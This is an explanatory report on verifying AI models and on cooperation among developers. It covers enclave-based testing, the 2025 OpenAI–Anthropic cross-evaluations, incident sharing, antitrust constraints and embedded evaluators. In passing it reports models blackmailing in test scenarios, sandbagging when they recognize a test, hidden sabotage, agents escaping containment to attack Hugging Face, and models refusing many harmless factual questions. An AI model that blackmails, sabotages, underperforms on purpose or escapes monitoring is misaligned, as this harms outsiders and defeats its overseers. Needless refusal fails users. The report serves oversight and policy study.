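The technical work went well, but elections changed the leadership in both countries. According to Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, the new administrations decided to "call it a success, and walk away." Scientists kept developing the equipment and demonstrated a prototype in 2009. Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the project's draft agreement could still be the basis for a real one.

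Britain tried a different approach by working with a country that has no nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* recounts that in 2007 Margaret Beckett, then foreign secretary, offered Britain as a "disarmament laboratory." Under the UK-Norway Initiative, which began that year, British and Norwegian specialists built an information barrier together and rehearsed an inspection. In the 2009 rehearsal they swapped roles, so Norway played the country that owned the weapon and Britain sent the inspectors. An ordinary radioactive source stood in for the weapon's material. Britain could not legally show the Norwegians a real design, so the exercise tested whether people can gain confidence in an inspection when one side must learn nothing about weapons. Two AI testing teams could swap roles in the same way, taking turns guarding a harmless secret.

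All these barriers measure the secret and then hide it. Glaser and colleagues proposed a way to avoid recording it at all, based on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their example, Alice wants to convince Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that they match. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both buckets to check that the totals match.

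If the totals are equal, the bags almost certainly held the same number of marbles. But Bob never knew how many marbles the last two buckets started with, so he learns almost nothing about how many each bag held. If the bags are unequal, Alice can make the totals match only by making one pair of buckets unequal in advance and hoping that Bob leaves that pair until last, a chance of one in ten. After three rounds, her chance of succeeding in all of them is one in 1,000.

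*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014) applies the idea to warheads, using neutron counts in place of marbles. The owner loads pairs of detectors with matching random numbers, and the inspectors then send neutrons through a reference warhead and the inspected object. In one example, a detector starts at 5 and the measurement adds 4. The counter goes back to 0 after 7, so it shows 1. A matching detector behind an identical object also shows 1, so the inspectors see that the two counts agree without learning that the measurement added 4. In simulations, the comparison revealed the removal of 800 grams of plutonium.

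Laboratory work has since shown that the principle is sound. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) confirmed that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. They used detectors without electronics, which leaves fewer places to hide a recorder. But *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023) reported that nobody had still fully worked out an optimal procedure.

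Comparing two secret objects is much easier with AI models than with warheads, because testers can check whether two files have the same fingerprint. Finding out what a model can do is harder. AI testers want to know this, whereas warhead inspectors can stop once they know that an object matches the reference. The closest precedent for testing what a model can do is the Trilateral Initiative's list of properties with agreed limits. Glaser and colleagues point out that once the limits are fixed, the owner knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go unnoticed. Likewise, a developer that knows the passing score knows how dangerous its model can be and still pass.

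### Leaks and errors that remain

A signed score applies to one exact file, but the developer may deploy a different one. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the deployed model in an enclave as well, so that each answer comes with proof that it came from the tested model. A company might offer this proof to its customers, but a government would be very unlikely to offer it to a rival for its own military systems. Even if the weights match, the filters, instructions and tools around a model also affect what it does, so the fingerprints would have to cover those too, and every update would require a new test. A model might also recognize a test and deliberately do badly, and the enclave would still certify the low score.

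Secrets can also leak through side channels, which are by-products of computing such as the time or electricity it uses. Suppose the model fails most hacking tasks within a minute but takes an hour on those it completes. A cloud company that could see how long each task took could work out which ones the model completed, even though the enclave released only the total. Making every task take the same time would stop this leak but waste a lot of computing.

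Researchers have found several ways to attack existing enclaves. Attestation helps by showing which version of the software is running, so the parties can refuse one with a known flaw. Large models add another risk because they have to run on several GPUs. Google's trial used a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, while a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would need at least 13 of them. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary information about the model.

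A developer cannot easily make a model forget test questions that have leaked into its training data. Trask and colleagues cite two studies of such leaks. Xu and colleagues (2024) found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models they examined, and Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) found that leaks inflate scores more in larger models. An enclave can keep questions from the developer during a test, but it cannot protect questions that leaked beforehand. Testers therefore need a reserve of unused questions, as MLCommons had, and should retire any they have sent over an ordinary connection.

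Keeping questions secret also makes it harder to find mistakes in them. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems. Those problems came from professional mathematicians, and people at two organizations had access to many of the answers. A government's secret questions about weapons would have far fewer readers, so some errors might never be found.

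## Arranging tests and incident reports between competing companies

Rivals can use an enclave to run a secret test on a secret model, but they can also learn a lot about each other's models without one. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, which anyone could already pay to use, over ordinary remote connections. Few secrets were at stake, so the main obstacles were commercial interest and the law.

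### The OpenAI–Anthropic tests

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's models. Both published their results on August 27, Anthropic in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) and OpenAI in a parallel post (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company switched off some of the filters around its own models that would have blocked the test prompts, but kept the safeguards trained into them.

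The tests mostly measured what the models tend to do. Anthropic had a version of Claude invent the situations and play the users in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Another copy of Claude scored the results, usually without being told which model had produced them. OpenAI tested whether models follow their operator's instructions when a user tries to override them, whether they resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), and whether they make up facts or scheme.

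| Test | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Claude models refused as many as 70%; o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but made more false statements |
| Harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped, usually after a simple direct request; o3 was more cautious |
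| Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | o3 in about 4% of conversations, Sonnet 4 in less than 1% |
| Blackmail in an invented scenario | Anthropic | o3 in 9% of runs, o4-mini in 1% |

These scores were already dated when they appeared, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1. But anyone who tests a rival's model is likely to run into the same problems these testers did.

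Each company's tools suited its own models. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors using its tools in about 6% of all conversations. The mismatch could make a rival's models look safer than they were. In a test of hidden sabotage, Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the gap to their own software, which discarded the OpenAI models' reasoning between steps.

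OpenAI's automatic grader made the opposite error, sometimes marking a tactful refusal as a failure, and it did so more often with Claude. In one case, a landlord who despised people with disabilities asked how to appear professional and follow anti-discrimination law. Claude Opus 4 listed lawful ways to screen tenants, and the grader counted this as giving in to the jailbreak. Another test favored Claude because OpenAI had collected the trick prompts by attacking its own models. Both companies warned against exact comparisons.

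Both companies published results that were favorable to their rival's models. Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall, and OpenAI reported that Claude was slightly better than o3 at prioritizing an operator's instructions over a user's. But the companies had exchanged results before publishing, and each could point to a newer model that did better. Evaluating an unreleased model would have been a harder test of their honesty.

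They also drew different lessons about the effort involved. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and thought common software would make the next round easier. Bowman and colleagues said that such close coordination takes a lot of organizing and would remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. They preferred to publish tests for anyone to use, which avoids negotiating with a rival but lets developers train for the tests.

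### Access withdrawn and a second deal abandoned

On August 1, 2025, after the testing but before publication, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). It said OpenAI's engineers had used its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, breaking terms of service that forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing products. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that Anthropic promised to keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety evaluations but did not say whether OpenAI would still qualify. OpenAI called the decision disappointing and noted that Anthropic still had access to its models.

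The dispute shows how hard it is to separate safety testing from product research, since the same prompt can measure a danger and reveal a weakness in a rival's product. OpenAI had reportedly compared Claude with its own models on coding and creative writing, as well as on self-harm and other safety subjects.

The 2025 tests also produced a large amount of text. If Anthropic ran the full set of conversations with each model, it received about 26,000 replies from each. Rivals could use such replies for distillation.

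OpenAI and Anthropic apparently came close to a more formal arrangement later. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes a legally binding agreement under which each company would test the other's commercial models and keep none of the data. It presents the talks as still under way in September 2026. Its source, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, places the near-deal before the year's security incidents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relays a podcast's summary that the companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. The Information's wording fits Ehsan's account better than Rai's.

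Neither company appears to have published a second round of mutual results by early December 2026, but Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was working on safety steps with Anthropic and Google. In November, OpenAI signed outside testing agreements with four independent evaluators, none of them a rival developer, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

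### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body described earlier, signed a standing agreement to share information with each other. This requires less of them than mutual testing does. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that sharing is voluntary and that the members' experts and lawyers spent about a year defining what the agreement would cover.

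Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak or a way to corrupt training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to break into or manipulate models, including information about who is behind them and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping with weapons or cyberattacks.

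None of these categories covers prices, customers, release plans, weights or training methods. The full agreement is not public, as an online commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it. The commenter thinks private sharing could still help, because a company's lawyers and press office may let a rival see research that they would not let the company publish.

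In June 2026 the Forum still had the same six members, its director told Congress (Meserole, 2026). Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked the following month, was not a member. Those who most need a warning may be customers, software companies or hospitals that an AI agent can reach, and an agreement between developers does not cover them.

In slides for a US standards agency, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company tells an authority what happened within a set time, and from incident response, in which the people affected work in real time to contain the damage. The Forum treats warning victims as separate from information sharing, so a company could fully honor the sharing agreement without having a plan to warn them.

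There is little public evidence of how well the agreement works. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says members have shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that this has helped them make their models safer. Because this is the Forum's own account, it is better evidence that members use the channel than that the channel prevents accidents. More than a year after the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still calling for clearer legal protection to encourage sharing.

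The best-known use in 2026 was to detect copying. A business commentary titled *Frontier Model Forum* cites a Bloomberg report that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing ways to detect distillation by Chinese companies. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* gives a similar account, adding that distillation may reproduce 80% to 90% of a leading model's performance with much less computing power. Both are weak sources for the details, but the motive is easy to believe, because each company loses business when someone copies its model and gives up very little by telling the others how to spot copying.

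Members also have a safety reason to cooperate against copying, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But they may be less open about their own failures.

### Why companies keep failures to themselves

Reporting a failure hurts the company that reports it and mostly benefits others. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the Forum's six members has one serious incident a year, and that reporting it sets the company back 3 units through embarrassment, legal risk and help to rivals, but benefits each of the other five by 1 unit. If everyone reports, each company loses 3 units and gains 5, for a net gain of 2. But whatever the others do, each company is 3 units better off keeping quiet, because it avoids the loss and still benefits from any reports the others make.

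A confidential channel removes much of the embarrassment of reporting an incident. But even if the harm to the reporting company falls to 0.5 units, it is still slightly better off keeping quiet. The other five could threaten to stop sharing with a company that never reports, which would then lose 5 units, far more than the 0.5 it saves by keeping quiet. The threat only works if they can find out that the company had an incident, but the most worrying failures may happen on a developer's own servers.

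Bad publicity could do especially serious harm in 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public and investors could compare them on safety as well as sales. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI paused some work on its models in August, Anthropic had just insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to carry on. A company being compared with its competitor in this way would find it hard to send that competitor a list of its own near misses.

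Legal risk also deters the company that would receive a warning. Ehsan reports Elon Musk's argument that a developer would face enormous liability if it released a model after a rival had formally warned it of a danger. Some lawyers would therefore prefer not to get the warning. From the public's point of view this is a poor reason, because the danger is the same either way. But it could explain why a deal might fail after reaching the lawyers. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, ITPro reports. The lawsuit will probably make companies less willing to put their failures in writing.

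Detailed reports also help rivals build better products. A developer that explains how its agents escaped may have to describe the tools it gives them, how long they can work unaided, and how it monitors them. The agents' most impressive actions are also evidence of how capable the next model will be. A rival's sales staff could also use an incident report to win over the developer's customers, many of whom can switch models fairly easily.

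Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued by contrast that companies have a strong incentive to fix their models' behavior because nobody buys a dangerous product. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, a French report on the antitrust risks of AI companies slowing down, describes his view. His argument is reasonable for faults that customers notice, such as a coding tool deleting their files, but weaker for harm to outsiders, since Hugging Face could not have avoided the attack by choosing a different supplier.

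A company can also release only its flattering results, as in the leaderboard case described earlier. The 2025 exercise reduced this problem by having the tester rather than the developer publish the results. But a company that agrees to be tested may still choose which models to make available for testing, and would prefer ones it expected to do well.

Employees may know about failures that their employers don't report. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three staff members in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of them said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Specialists who fear for their jobs will probably say only what their lawyers have approved.

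### What competition law allows

Companies often mention competition law as another reason for caution. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that breaks it can face criminal fines, and private parties can sue for three times their losses. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements whose aim or effect is to restrict competition, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

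Lawyers checking a planned safety exchange would go through roughly these steps:

1. **Look for an agreement.** A company that decides by itself to delay a model is outside both rules. Two companies that tell each other their plans and then delay together may not be, even without a written contract, because a court can infer an agreement from what they did.
2. **Identify what the agreement restricts.** American courts condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide up customers without asking whether they did any good, and usually treat a bare agreement to cut output the same way. They judge most other cooperation by its actual effects.
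3. **Weigh the effects.** If the agreement harms competition, the companies have to show a real benefit to competition, and they can still lose if they could have achieved it in a less restrictive way. European law has a similar exception for agreements that bring progress, pass a fair share of the benefit to consumers, contain only necessary restrictions, and leave enough competition.
4. **Strip out commercial information.** Specialists can share a flaw without revealing a launch date. Companies often have a lawyer attend the meetings to stop discussions that drift.
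5. **Check who is left out.** A test that only the largest companies can afford may keep smaller ones out of the market.
6. **Look for special protection,** from a statute or a competition authority.

Applied to the kinds of cooperation in this section, the steps give roughly these results:

| What the companies do | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share a jailbreak or signs of an attack | Low | The information is technical |
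| Test each other's released models | Low | Each still decides alone what to sell |
| Exchange incident notices | Low | They need not mention products or plans |
| Share results from unreleased models | Moderate | The results show what a rival will soon sell |
| Adopt a common safety test | Moderate | It may shut out smaller developers |
| Jointly cut off a customer suspected of distillation | High | It is a joint refusal to deal |
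| Agree to delay releases or training | High | It limits output and innovation |

The low-risk rows have official support. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce US competition law, said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covers technical facts such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output or strategic plans. By analogy, sharing a jailbreak report should carry little antitrust risk. A report that a model tends to blackmail people is less similar to cyber threat information, but it is just as technical.

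The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some further protection in the US. It makes courts weigh the effects of a joint research venture instead of condemning it outright. If the partners notify the government, anyone who sues them can recover only actual losses, not triple that amount. But the government then publishes the partners' names and the purpose of the venture, so the act is of little use to companies that want to keep their collaboration secret. It also does not cover agreements that restrict a partner's other research, unless the restriction is needed to protect secrets. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* therefore calls the protection partial.

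The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further, but only for cybersecurity information. It exempts companies from US competition law when they exchange signs of a cyber threat, or defenses against one, for security purposes. An account of how a hacker stole a model's weights would probably qualify, but a test showing that a model flatters its users would not. Congress let the act expire in the autumn of 2025 and then revived it for only a few months, so it is an unreliable basis for a permanent arrangement, and companies have to check that it is in force each time they share something.

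If a plan's legality is less clear, companies can request a business review, in which the Justice Department says whether it would object. The department answered favorably in 2000 when an electricity research institute wanted to help energy companies share information about cyber threats. A favorable letter doesn't stop private lawsuits, but it makes a government case unlikely. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust work, has said that any leading AI company with a concern would get a meeting, and the department is reportedly considering new guidance, according to Mondaq.

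Most of the officials and lawyers who have commented think safety exchanges are already lawful. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the antitrust division, said legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

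The strongest evidence that competition law does not prevent rivals from cooperating is that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and the Forum's members signed their agreement, both without a special exemption. The law probably makes company lawyers slower and more careful, but it does not explain why so little testing between rivals has followed.

### Why an agreement on pace is harder

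In September 2026, when Amodei proposed pacing the frontier, he also asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The narrow waiver could cover a discussion of how to test a model, whereas the broad exemption would let competitors decide together how fast to improve their products.

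Slower product improvement is one of the harms that competition law is meant to prevent. Article 101 lists agreements that limit or control technical development among those it prohibits. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering might be unsafe. The society could pursue safety in other ways, but it could not argue that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed on a six-month delay would risk making much the same argument.

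A delay also requires companies to share more commercially sensitive information than a test does. To check that nobody is cheating, each company would have to know when the others planned to train and release models, and how much computing power they were using. The companies could use the same information to divide up the market.

A European case suggests that rival companies can work together on a technical problem but cannot agree to stop competing on how well they solve it. German carmakers worked together on technology for cleaning exhaust gases, then agreed not to clean them better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion, Clubic reports. It accepted other parts of their cooperation, such as a standard design for the filler neck of the tank that holds the cleaning fluid.

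The case is an imperfect comparison, because the carmakers agreed to provide less environmental protection, while AI companies would be agreeing to provide more safety. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He also relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which permits a restriction that a legitimate joint project needs to work. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, quoted in Clubic, thinks the companies put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down. He thinks they should have emphasized developing safety procedures together and treated any delay as a consequence.

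Bergmayer's advice concerns the substance of an agreement as well as its wording. Suppose five companies agree not to release a model until it passes a certain containment test. A company that solves the problem in a week can release its model the following week, so the companies still compete and have a reason to get better at containment. Under a fixed six-month delay, the best-prepared company has to wait as long as the least prepared. The test could still be unlawful if the companies made it harder than safety required, or designed it so that only their own models could pass.

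Opponents of an exemption suspect that this is the real plan. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, everyone should be "deeply suspicious" when companies ask for an exemption and more regulation at the same time. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules under the protection of a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The debate continued in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown would be ordinary safety cooperation or would need special protection.

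A government can avoid much of the antitrust difficulty by making the rule itself. US law lets competitors lobby together for regulation, and companies that obey the same legal requirement are not conspiring. The White House accord on superintelligence is voluntary, so it doesn't give the same protection. But CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the deadlines its signatories set in December concern internal controls and outside auditors, and a deadline for hiring an auditor is much easier to defend than an agreed release date.

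### Confidential ratings for nuclear plants

The US nuclear industry found a way to penalize companies for hiding their problems. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant, the companies that ran American reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years. They watch people work, compare what they see with the industry's best practice, and rate the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

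INPO does not publish the ratings, but the chief executives of the member companies learn how each other's plants were rated. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the ratings into account when it sets a plant's premiums. An executive who ignores a bad rating therefore pays more for insurance and loses standing with the other chief executives.

The companies also depend on each other more directly. Under a federal law, if a reactor accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute, and they can owe more than $100 million per reactor. In the earlier example, this is like charging the five other companies for an accident at the sixth, which gives them good reason to find out what the sixth is hiding.

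Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO, describes a case that shows both the strength and the slowness of peer pressure. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a harsh assessment of the company's management, which helped to force out its top executives soon afterward.

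Reactors did become more reliable. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, since the government tightened its own rules over the same period and owners earned more by keeping their reactors running. The inspections could also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, damage that neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed.

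AI developers could copy the visits fairly easily. A team drawn from several companies could inspect how a developer contains its agents and give it a confidential rating, without asking for weights or product plans. The consequences would be harder to copy, because AI developers have no mutual insurer of this kind and no law makes them pay for each other's accidents. Most nuclear companies were local monopolies when they founded INPO, so a visitor from another plant was not competing for their customers. Because AI developers do compete, an inspection team might need to consist mainly of former employees, or of specialists who agree not to work on competing products for a while.

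### Pilots' reports without names

American aviation instead rewarded people who reported. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The government created the Aviation Safety Reporting System soon afterwards. The Federal Aviation Administration pays for it, but NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that punishes them for breaking the rules. A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller sends NASA a description of what went wrong. Analysts read it and may telephone the sender for details. They then return the part of the form that identifies the sender and remove names and other identifying details from the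 report before adding it to a public database. If the danger is urgent, they alert the people who can fix it.

The returned part of the form is valuable to the sender because it proves that they made the report. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it will normally waive the penalty, provided the pilot reported within ten days, did not break the rule on purpose, and has no recent violations. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. In the earlier example, reporting now brings a benefit that may outweigh its disadvantages.

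The system has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people trust it. But the reports can't be used to measure how often something happens, because pilots who fear a penalty have more reason to file one. The number of accidents the reports have prevented is also hard to estimate, since aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades.

Removing names would protect six AI developers much less than it protects hundreds of thousands of pilots. Readers would almost immediately identify the company in a report that a swarm of agents had escaped during a hacking test. The organization running the system could wait and combine several similar incidents into one notice, but a delay of months would make the warning less useful. It could also share only the flaw and the fix, for instance by telling developers that agents had escaped through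 a software-download service and leaving out the model, the task and the date.

The reward for reporting would have to be different too. The FAA can waive penalties because it has the power to impose them, but AI developers mostly have no such regulator. A state law that did impose penalties could reduce them for a company that reported quickly and had not caused the failure deliberately. Victims could still sue, as they should be able to, but the company's lawyers would have at least one reason to recommend reporting.

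Reports could also come from individual employees, as they do in aviation. An engineer who noticed a near miss could write to a neutral body without asking the legal department. For this to work, companies would have to promise in employment contracts not to punish employees for such reports, and the form would have to leave out details that could reveal trade secrets. Even then, if only three people had seen an incident, a manager might recognize it and work out who reported it.

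## Giving governments and outside evaluators access to unreleased models

Developers have shown more of their unreleased models to governments and nonprofit testers than to each other, probably because these outsiders don't sell competing products. But the outsiders have no right to this access. Each developer decides who gets it, and many of the terms are secret.

### What the government agreements cover

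OpenAI and Anthropic made the first American testing agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. CAISI later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI described the terms only broadly:

| Term | What CAISI announced in May 2026 | What the announcement left open |
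|---|---|---|
| Timing | Tests before release, and again afterwards | How long before release testers get the model |
| Depth | Models that often have reduced safeguards or none | Whether testers see weights, training data or the model's private reasoning |
| Setting | Classified testing is possible | Which tests are classified |
| Readers | Experts from across the government can take part and give feedback | Which agencies get the results, and what they may use them for |
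| Publication | The number of completed evaluations | Whether a developer can block a report |

In late 2024, UK AISI and the body now called CAISI published joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Agreements of this kind can therefore allow publication. Outsiders cannot tell whether the government or the developers have since chosen more secrecy.

The arrangement is also voluntary. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a system for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains, but he did not make it compulsory. A company can join this arrangement without signing the White House accord on superintelligence, or sign the accord without joining. Microsoft was among the five developers on CAISI's list in May but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia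 later signed it without having been on that list.

### From access to report: Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI has recently published more about individual models than CAISI has. In spring 2026 it got early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic considered too powerful for general release. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the institute's task was to find out whether the model was a real step up in hacking ability. It had run the same kinds of tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with older models.

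The institute began with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a weakness in a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It averaged the results of five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

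These exercises test separate skills, whereas a real attack combines dozens of steps. The institute had therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. In ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, Mythos took over the whole network three times, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

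However, the network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. On a second network, which imitated industrial equipment, Mythos got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test showed little about whether it could attack the equipment itself.

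In May the institute tested a newer version of the same model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version took over the company network in six of ten runs and the industrial one in three of ten. The rise from three to six on the company network could easily be luck, since two equally good versions would show a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The industrial result is better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that network before. It came only about a month after the model's launch, so a government that had tested Mythos once would soon have been relying on an outdated result.

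In its April report, the institute disclosed how many runs it made, how long they could last and what the networks lacked. It did not disclose when its access began, which safeguards Anthropic had switched off, or whether Anthropic could ask for changes before publication.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a model shortly before release comes too late to prevent some harms. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model can do serious harm while only its developer is using it, for instance by sabotaging the training of its successor. Safety also depends on the developer's precautions, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to do the work itself. But the Hugging Face attack supports its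 argument, because the agents broke out during OpenAI's internal testing.

An embedded evaluator is an outside tester who works inside a developer with continuing access to its systems. When Dario Amodei called for pacing frontier AI development in September 2026, he pledged that Anthropic would admit such evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Altman spoke of "employee-like access," according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

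Anthropic started with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and had already reviewed some of Anthropic's work. For one 2025 review, METR relied on internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Under the new, broader arrangement, six METR staff have Anthropic computers, office space, and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information, or the model's architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

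Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing what Anthropic has written about chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but evaluators may challenge them publicly. The third tier adds employee-like access and so far includes only METR.

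OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on November 16. Besides METR and Apollo, they are Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. The terms vary a good deal:

| Evaluator and developer | Length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Began in October 2026 | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions |
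| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months, six staff | Agreed models, periods and records, and pre-approved employees | Two reports, from which OpenAI may have confidential evidence removed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including their private reasoning, and selected internal tests | Results on released models only, with possible redactions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its team will study at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI but cannot publish results about it, even though models in internal use are the kind that Apollo worries about. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will be the only independent check on the unpublished results.

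Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack. She thought only two of them could really talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

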